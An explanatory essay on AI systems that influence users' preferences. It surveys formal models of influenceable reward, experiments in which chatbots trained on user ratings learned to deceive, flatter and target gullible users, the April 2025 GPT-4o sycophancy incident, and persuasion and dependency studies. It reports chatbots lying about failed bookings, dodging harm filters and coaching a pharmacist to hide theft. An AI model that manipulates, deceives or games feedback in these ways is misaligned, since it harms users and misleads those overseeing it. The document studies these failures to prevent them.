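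The AI would then weight each preference by its strength and combine them, letting the person's second-order preferences adjust the weights. Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 6 and her wish to stay healthy has a weight of 5. If her wish to be rid of the craving halves the craving's weight to 3, her wish to stay healthy outweighs it. Her brother has the same two preferences, with the same weights, but has never thought about whether he wants to crave cigarettes, so his craving still outweighs his wish to stay healthy. Strong enough second-order preferences could even change how the AI combines preferences. Armstrong aims for an adequate result, not the best one, and hopes that a rich enough future would have room for most of what people want.

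If Cleo wants to become more easygoing, this method gives less weight to her stubborn preferences. It makes no such adjustment for someone who merely wouldn't mind changing. Ben has expressed no preference about what his own preferences should be, so they stay as they are.

Critics answer that many people have poor second-order preferences or have never examined them. A man raised in a strict sect, for example, might be ashamed of his doubts and want them to have no influence on him. The AI would give those doubts less weight, build a stable goal from his remaining preferences, and perhaps preserve for centuries a view he would have abandoned after a few good conversations. The same could happen to people brought up to expect little and to disapprove of wanting more. One critic would rather slow the race to build advanced AI until people agree on better ways of reasoning about values.

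Armstrong replied that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their second-order ones. That helps the man with doubts, but somebody then has to decide whose second-order preferences deserve less trust, which the proposal was supposed to leave to each person. Armstrong also admitted that a stable goal will disappoint anyone who wants moral growth to continue indefinitely.

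Newer proposals still rely on people to assess their own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* requires, among other things, that a person endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it with the preferences she has at the end. Armstrong relies on judgments people make along the way, in ordinary situations, and he would not let the AI influence which situations count as ordinary. Without that restriction, an AI could count Cleo's situation as ordinary even if she had just spent a month being persuaded to favor the hall.

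## A mathematical model of an AI that can change its user

Armstrong's restriction works only if designers can tell when an AI is influencing someone and whether its goal rewards it for doing so. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan built a mathematical model for determining both in simple cases. Their paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later orders fast food and tells the assistant to ignore her earlier instruction.

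If the assistant's designers trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. In that case, Alice ends up satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. Russell had made the general point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system that aims at people's future satisfaction has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

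In 2022 Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this incentive using simulated users of a recommender system, the software that chooses what people see on a site such as YouTube. They used records of past behavior to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes. They defined a range of safe changes, such as those that would have happened without the recommender, and penalized recommenders for moving tastes outside it. The penalized recommenders avoided manipulating the users and still kept them engaged. But the users were simulated, so the results are weak evidence about how much real recommenders change people.

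### States, actions and changing rewards

Machine-learning researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. States are the situations the AI might face, and actions are what it can do in them. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function scores each step. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and the location of the dirt, an action might be a left turn, and the reward might be one point for each patch it cleans. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

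Carroll and colleagues add a fifth part, Θ, so that the reward function can change. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, is ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of mental states the user could be in, and each mental state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.

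A mental state includes anything that affects the user's judgment, such as her beliefs and moods. A user who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten may therefore seem to have a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change in hunger should count as a change in preferences, but they don't expect current preference-learning methods to distinguish them reliably.

Any of a user's reward functions can score any step, including steps when she was in a different mental state. In ordinary life, too, a sober woman can have firm views about whether her friends should give her the car keys when she is drunk.

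A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have. If a woman would want her photos backed up whatever her mood, the case is unambiguous, and the AI can back them up without deciding which mood to trust. In an ambiguous case, the AI's designers have to decide which of the user's preferences count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

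At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. Under his ordinary preferences, a step with conspiracy theories scores −100 and a step without them scores 10. Under his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, a step with them scores 100 and a step without them scores −100. Over three steps, the totals depend on which of Bob's two sets of preferences we use.

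| Preferences used for scoring | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| His original ones at every step | 30 | −300 |
| A conspiracy theorist's at every step | −300 | 300 |
| Those he has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

The first two rows favor different policies, so the case is normatively ambiguous. A recommender trained to collect clicks over time maximizes something close to the third row, real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory subtracts 100 points because Bob still has his original preferences when he sees it, but each later one adds 100.

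Over H steps, influencing Bob therefore scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone scores 10H. Over two steps, the scores are 0 for influencing him and 20 for leaving him alone; over three, they are 100 and 30. An AI that maximizes real-time reward will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever its horizon is longer than two steps.

The numbers show that Bob is better off only if a point means the same to each self, which Pettigrew's weighted average also assumes. If Bob hated the prospect of changing, he could have protected himself, with a horizon of 50 steps, by giving the first conspiracy theory a score of −10,000. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could inflate his own scores in response, and neither self would ever have a reason to stop.

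Real-time reward can even favor something that the user never wants. An example from Carroll and colleagues can be pictured as an app that sends notifications. In his ordinary mood, a user scores a step without a notification at 5 and a step with one at 0. Each notification puts him in a generous mood for the next step, when he scores silence at 25 and a notification at 20. He prefers silence by five points in both moods. Yet three silent steps score 15, while two notifications followed by silence score 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The AI therefore sends notifications because they raise the scores he gives afterward. Someone who thinks that only good moods matter might accept this result, but an AI acting on that view would no longer be satisfying the user's preferences.

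Bob's numbers also fit a case where influence seems good. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and leaving her alone scores 10. Once she is energized, a nudge scores 100 and leaving her alone scores −100. Any formula that uses only these numbers must treat Diana and Bob alike. If we think the AI should push Diana but not Bob, we must be relying on something missing from the numbers, such as whether the change depends on false beliefs. A more detailed description could distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could include everything relevant. They also point out that tired Diana may be fully entitled to stay on her couch.

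### The reluctant poet

Bob would be safe if the AI scored every step by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues show how this scoring rule can go wrong by adapting a story from Parfit about a man they call Derek. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

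The best policy by Derek's original preferences is to get him writing and keep him writing. Once he is a poet, each step is worth −10 by his new preferences. If a step lasts a year, twenty years as a poet would total −200 by those preferences.

An AI can have a reason to change someone even if that person's later preferences don't affect its score. Derek's new aversion to poetry doesn't itself raise his assistant's score, but the assistant causes it because doing so gives him the life he wanted. Real-time reward instead favors leaving Derek alone, so each way of scoring handles one of the two men well and the other badly.

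People could disagree about whether the assistant treats Derek badly. The skydiver's old wish lost its point when he became afraid, but Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. A good friend might well encourage him to start, but it is harder to defend a friend who is still pushing him ten years after he began to hate it.

Scoring by original preferences also makes the result depend heavily on when the designers measure them. If they first measured Bob's preferences after he had become a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, the AI would turn him back into one. Measuring again every year might not help, because Bob would still want the same things. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served a new patient's initial preferences might encourage habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

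### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the score that a user in mental state θ would give to step t. The user starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step t and ends in θ_H. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the AI maximizes the sum's expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Reason for using it | Main failure |
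|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Changes Bob even if the horizon is one step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The AI should gain nothing from new preferences | Pushes Derek into poetry and can lock preferences in |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) · r(θ, t) | People should be judged as they would have become without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry and gives no credit for further improvement |
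| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), if preferences develop exactly as under inaction | It forbids influence outright | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the next step only | An AI that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | Some preferences may be the right ones | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can push the user away from it |
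| ParetoUD | At least as good as inaction by every θ, with no further improvement that all accept | No possible self should lose because the AI exists | Often permits only inaction |

The initial objective is a strict earlier standard, and the final objective is a later standard. Coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged objective, except that it may use preferences nobody ever has. The natural-shifts objective gives the wrong result in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing, so the AI scores his whole life as a poet by that ambition.

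Under the final objective, the best policy is, oddly, to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, presumably because he then recovers his ambition in time to approve of all the poetry.

The researchers judge that only the constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD give acceptable results for Bob, Derek and the clickbait user without anyone choosing the right preferences beforehand, though they invite readers to disagree. Both do so by keeping the AI to its default behavior.

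Designers rarely choose one of these objectives explicitly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* matches existing training methods to them, but the match depends on simplifying assumptions. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final objective if we treat each word of a chatbot's reply as a step, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it. If we treat the whole reply as one step, the same training looks myopic. A reward function may also combine the judgments of many raters in many moods, and so represent preferences that no one has had. Experiments with trained chatbots are a more direct way to find out what such training rewards.

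### Long horizons, short horizons and clickbait

Bob's AI would leave him alone if it planned only two steps ahead, so short horizons might seem safer. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that partly supports this. It applies to a user with two possible reward functions, in a world without chance, where one action changes the user permanently. If the highest long-run average reward per step that the AI can get is greater after changing the user than without changing him, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change him.

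The reason is that the AI loses points only once, when it changes him, but gains points at every later step. Suppose it loses 1,000 points by changing a user, who then gives it one extra point a day. After 1,000 days, the AI starts to make a net gain, and a larger loss would only delay that point. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic in his case is similar. The theorem also covers good changes, such as teaching someone to enjoy cooking. A real system might never find the best policy.

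However, a short horizon can also encourage influence. Suppose a trusting reader gives 10 points to a clickbait headline and 8 to ordinary news, but after clicking on clickbait she trusts the site less and gives every headline 2. An AI that considers only the next step chooses clickbait. One that considers two steps can score 18 by showing news and then clickbait, but only 12 by starting with clickbait. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it will keep choosing news.

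YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But making people addicted takes many steps, so a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn how to do it.

Shortening the horizon can also backfire, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. We can imagine an AI that gets someone hooked on a phone game. The first two steps score −10 each, the third scores 9, and each later step scores one point less than the one before as the game gets stale. Leaving the person alone scores 1 per step. Getting them hooked scores more in total than leaving them alone only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. Designers who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive they were trying to prevent.

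It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching during that visit. If a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole visit, even though it looks myopic because it picks one video at a time.

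### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD first rules out any policy that even one of the user's possible selves considers worse than inaction. From the remaining policies, it chooses one that the AI can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's. ParetoUD doesn't forbid influence or depend on the horizon.

The test works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could talk Taylor into either career. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore permits the AI to encourage either career, though it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

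Bob's ordinary self would veto the conspiracy theories and Diana's tired self would veto the nudge, so the AI must do nothing for either of them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if designers can't find a useful action that passes the test, they should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice for a conspiracy recommender, but the test also rules out a personal trainer whose clients thank it after every workout.

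The test also gives a veto to any self the AI could create, even if the AI never creates it. Suppose an AI could tell Bob about a free vaccination clinic. The ordinary Bob would be grateful, but the AI could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would be appalled, so the test forbids telling him. A more persuasive AI could turn Bob into more kinds of person, so the test may permit it to do less.

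The villager Ben, who doesn't care which building the village gets, has less protection. Suppose the village will build a sports hall if the AI does nothing, and the AI plans to teach Ben to love libraries so that the village builds a library instead. The present Ben scores both buildings at 5, and the library-loving Ben would score the library at 10 and the hall at 5. If Ben could only stay as he is or become the library lover, neither version of him objects, and the AI may go ahead. If the AI could also teach him to value the hall at 10, the hall-loving Ben would object to the library, and the test would forbid the plan.

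Ada would object in either case, but the model has only one user. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to groups by letting θ stand for a society's combined preferences, which would require a rule for combining them. Giving a veto to every possible self of every villager would avoid the need for such a rule, but it would leave even fewer actions open to the AI.

### What counts as doing nothing

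Three of the eight objectives compare the AI with an inaction baseline, which describes how the user's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues also use this baseline to define influence. A policy influences the user if it makes any course her preferences might take more or less likely than it would be under the baseline, whether or not the AI gains from the change. Derek's aversion to poetry therefore counts as influence, even though it was a side effect.

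It is often unclear what doing nothing would mean, since a recommender, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the baseline and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. A chatbot could refuse to answer, but for someone who has relied on it for years, sudden silence could change her more than its usual replies would. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution wherever the baseline is hard to define.

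Even a clear baseline may not be worth preserving, because it protects people from being changed by the AI but not by anyone else. Suppose Bob's cousin is about to recruit him into a cult. If the AI does nothing, Bob will come to love the cult, so the constrained real-time objective forbids the AI to talk him out of it.

The model also assumes that the AI knows all of a user's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because no objective works well in every case even with perfect knowledge. A real system would have to estimate both, and could influence people without its designers noticing.

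### Adding preferences about being changed

In the model, a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) scores each step based on the state before it, the AI's action and the state afterwards. The function does not take the user's new mental state, θ′, as an input. Cleo, the villager who would accept modification, can therefore score the sports hall or the AI's attempts to promote it, but not becoming someone who loves the hall.

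Bob's −100 has the same limitation. He may dislike conspiracy theories, or he may enjoy reading them but dread what they would do to him. In the second case, he would be happy to see them if an AI could make them unpersuasive, but the model uses −100 in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes from one mental state to another. Suppose Ada scores being changed at −20 and Cleo scores it at 3. With the hall built, changing Cleo would raise the village's total by the earlier standard from 14 to 17, while changing Ada would lower it to −6. This improves on a table that ignores what Ada and Cleo think about being changed.

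But the AI can change these second-order preferences too, just as the second version of Parfit's drug made Ada glad to be an addict. The designers would still have to choose between her earlier and later scores.

Consent would require another addition. A person consents at a particular time to a particular request, so the state would have to record what the AI asked, what Cleo answered and what the AI had done to her beforehand. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a complete history fits into an ordinary Markov decision process if the state includes that history. For example, designers could deduct 1,000 points whenever the AI changes someone who hasn't first said yes.

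If changing Cleo gains the AI 10 points a step and talking her into agreeing loses it 5, the AI will talk her into it, as CelestAI did with Lars. The rule would also have to penalize bad ways of getting her to agree. Someone would have to specify which ways are bad, because the mathematics can be used to enforce an account of legitimate value change but not to derive one.

*Constructive Alignment*, which builds on this model, considers ParetoUD too conservative and instead limits how an AI may change people. It represents beliefs separately from preferences and forbids the AI from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would presumably make his beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't affect hers.

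A second limit caps how far the AI may move a person's preferences from a comparison path, both at each step and in total. The comparison can be no intervention or, for an educational program, the effect of a human tutor. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention comparison is inadequate when someone's existing path involves harm such as addiction. It doesn't specify how large the caps should be.

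The formula for the total cap adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change keeps using up the allowance every day. If a woman comes to love opera and stays one unit away from her old tastes, she reaches a cap of 30 in a month, even if she is glad of the change. The formula also compares average preferences, so an AI that pushed someone at random toward one of two opposite extremes could leave the average unchanged and appear to have no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of all the paths a person's preferences might take.

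*Constructive Alignment* sketches these limits as something designers set, with no requirement to ask the user. Ada would want her cap at zero, while Cleo might ask for a higher one. Letting each person set her own cap would give consent a role, provided that the AI couldn't influence her choice.

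## Chatbots trained on user approval and the users most easily influenced

In the mathematical model, the AI can predict exactly how Bob will react to conspiracy theories, but a real chatbot has to learn through training what its users reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model would learn if a company trained it directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

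Companies have good reasons to train chatbots on users' ratings, which are free and reflect what customers like. But this training lets a chatbot learn to treat different users differently, because a user may have described her job, her marriage and her worries before she rates a reply, while a paid rater usually tells the model nothing about himself.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need two answers to the same question.

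The conversations began from about 130,000 invented situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit and leave out the risks |
| Booking | News that a booking had succeeded, although the booking tool kept failing | Claim success, or talk them out of booking |
| Advice | The rest of the conversation, if they had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Persuade undecided users to try it |
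| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist considers taking medicine from her pharmacy and selling it to pay for her gambling. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan, and tells her to replace the stock exactly so that nobody notices.

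### Two users in a hundred

Many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist than approval of their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into a majority who rewarded good advice and a "gameable" minority who rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

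Some invented ratings show why. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 7.90, and one that encourages everyone averages 2.14. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02. The gain would shrink if gameable users were rarer, but it would not disappear as long as the chatbot could recognize them.

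The chatbot could recognize gameable users even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In one version of the experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. In another version, the descriptions didn't distinguish the groups, so the chatbot had to rely on the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the others. Its mistakes about who was gameable therefore harmed some people who would have rewarded honest advice.

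Most of this behavior did not modify users' preferences. One gameable user has tried for years to stop smoking but half hopes to hear that it's too late. He already has two conflicting desires, so the chatbot doesn't have to give him a new one, and he gives higher ratings to replies that serve the craving. Williams and colleagues called the behavior "feedback gaming" partly because it exploits weaknesses in how users give ratings, whereas deeper tampering would change their preferences or values. The advice setting is closer to the cases of Bob and Diana, since the chatbot gets an undecided person to do something that then changes how she rates the conversation.

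### Attempts to fix the chatbot

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made the gain in safety look larger than it was.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. But in the booking setting, the filter caught lies more easily than tactful discouragement, so the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging people from booking at all, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

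Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot's scores matched those of the original model. A test that averages over typical questions will usually miss behavior that only a few people see. Williams and colleagues suggest checking conversations like those the chatbot had in training, but outsiders can seldom see those conversations.

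When the researchers let the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That doesn't prove the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at a reply.

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are or how real people would react. Some details were also unrealistic, such as the booking tool that kept failing. Testing on real users would have required releasing a potentially harmful chatbot several times, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They also tried rewarding the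 chatbot over as many as ten exchanges, but training became unstable, so they couldn't properly test the prediction that longer horizons increase the incentive to influence users.

### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

Many users never say what they want from a conversation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of users who privately hoped to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts.

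Before training, the model told 34 percent of the writers at fault that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by three to four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation seekers among the training users. The model also told more of the blameless writers that they weren't in the wrong, so training made it more likely to side with writers in both groups but left its ability to distinguish them about the same.

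Asking to be told if they were in the wrong barely protected writers from flattery. Among writers who were at fault, the share whom the model cleared of blame rose by 11 percentage points if they asked for honesty and by 13 if they made no request. In the village, Ada would ask for a frank opinion and get flattery because the chatbot learned from people who like it. The cause is the same averaging that hides differences among raters when their ratings are pooled.

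When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like the chatbot in the earlier experiment. It told at least 96 percent of the writers who asked for validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and it was stricter with the other writers than the original model had been. Hiding people's traits from a chatbot therefore leaves the incentive to flatter in place and spreads the flattery to people who don't want it.

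Zhang and colleagues also relied on simulated users, mostly with one small model. They then looked at six usable models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. Five of them more often endorsed writers who were at fault and asked for honesty than the models they were built from did. Those models differed from their originals in several ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the cause.

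### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it didn't publish an experiment separating the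 effects of the changes.

Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for flattery, and the company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

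OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That fits the results with simulated users, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o singled out people who were easy to influence. It seems to have become more agreeable in general, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues found. OpenAI didn't report whether the flattery changed what anyone believed or wanted.

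*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in public use, describes similar problems. It explains that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. They also tend to rate the final answer but not a useful clarifying question that came before it. A model trained directly on these ratings can learn to be flattering and long-winded. The developers decided to use predicted ratings only as an additional way to rank possible replies.

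### Changed beliefs and changed choices

A woman who talks to a chatbot every night may have formed a new belief, a new desire, or just a habit. Strictly speaking, only the new desire is a change in preference.

The strongest evidence that AI can influence people is about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practiced for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

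The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This is reassuring if the information is accurate and balanced. But an AI could also change Cleo's mind with ten true facts while leaving out the ten on the other side, and its speed would help it do that too.

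People may not notice when an adviser is working against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20 percent would have chosen the inferior option anyway, that increase would raise the share to between 56 and 67 percent. The experiment shows that users' approval is a poor test for a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that training on approval would produce one, because the researchers gave the advisers theirs.

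Studies disagree about how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it adapts its arguments to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts an experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive with larger experiments in which personalization had only small effects. But the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained only had to distinguish users who would reward encouragement from those who wouldn't, so it didn't need tailored arguments.

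*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair it than people who talked with a less flattering one. They also rated the flattering chatbot's responses more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why users were less willing to make up. Some participants may have become surer that they were right without caring any less about making up. The paper concludes that anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are vulnerable or know little about technology.

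### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

One large trial came closer to measuring changes in preference and habit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to one. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

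In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only four points, because people had come to like the friendly versions less and the cold ones more. Companies that choose models by asking people about a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly model later.

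But people who talked with the friendly versions also became more attached to them. Averaged over the month, they reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended than those who talked with the cold versions. They were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, after adjustment for their initial interest. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

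The wish for future companionship is the best evidence here that using a chatbot can change a preference, although participants only stated an intention and were not later observed acting on it. The sadness is weaker evidence because it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose a daily routine even if their preferences haven't changed.

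Over the month, about 23 percent of all participants came to like their AI less but became more distressed at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that one additional person shows it for every 23 people who talk with a friendly version instead of a cold one. If the friendly version also discusses emotional topics and the cold one discusses politics, the figure is one in 11. These effects are modest in a general population, but they would involve many people if hundreds of millions used such chatbots.

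Despite participants' attachment, the friendly versions had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health after a month compared with the cold ones, and participants didn't find them more helpful. The friendly versions also slightly increased participants' belief that AI systems are conscious, by about five points.

People became most attached to moderately friendly models, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of friendliness. An optimizer that maximized how much people wanted to talk to it would settle at about that level, and the preferences it had changed would help to justify the choice.

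### Approval at the time and approval later

Experiments last weeks at most and seldom include people in crisis. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude to classify the conversations and looked for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgments for them, or let it make personal decisions that didn't reflect their values.

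Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an emergency or a mental health crisis. The risks were greater in these conversations, though people in crisis also bring up subjects on which any adviser could do more harm.

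Often the idea came from the user, rather than from the AI as in the usual picture of manipulation. Someone would describe a suspicion that the government or a former partner was watching him, Claude would confirm it, and he would build on the confirmation.

Among these conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those that carried a moderate or severe risk. A company that trains on these ratings might therefore get more conversations of the same kind. The ratings don't show that users preferred being misled, because users rated whole conversations and never saw alternative replies.

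Later approval depended on what had happened. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, and regretted it at once. One typical complaint was "it wasn't me." Conversations with signs of this harm received fewer thumbs-ups than average. Most people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, though some had ended relationships or lost money. Their conversations received more thumbs-ups than average.

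The method partly explains the difference. The researchers often identified unwanted messages by looking for regret, so it isn't surprising that those users gave lower ratings. The researchers also saw each conversation separately and would have missed anyone who felt regret a month later and never told Claude. Even so, the people with false beliefs show the weakness of judging by later approval. If a chatbot gives someone a false belief, her later approval may depend on that belief, whereas someone who sent a message that didn't sound like her can still compare it with what she wanted to say.

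None of this is clear evidence that Claude changed people's deeper values. The researchers found no confirmed cases of users adopting moral judgments at odds with their own values, but they doubted that a single conversation would reveal such a change. A person whose values had changed gradually might have nothing to complain about.

### What developers ask of their chatbots

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a move toward the later standard. This would probably reduce the overvaluing of friendliness, since people's enthusiasm fades within a month. But it wouldn't help someone who had come to believe that the government was following him and was grateful to the chatbot for agreeing. Optimizing for long-term satisfaction also gives a system more time to benefit from changing its users, as the mathematical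 model shows.

OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, include standards besides user satisfaction. OpenAI explicitly discourages flattery, and in the 2025 versions it also tells its models not to steer users through manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis. A chatbot that followed these rules couldn't give Cleo only the ten facts that favor the sports hall, even if she was pleased with the hall afterwards. The rules limit how a model may influence people, so they apply no matter which standard is used to judge the result.

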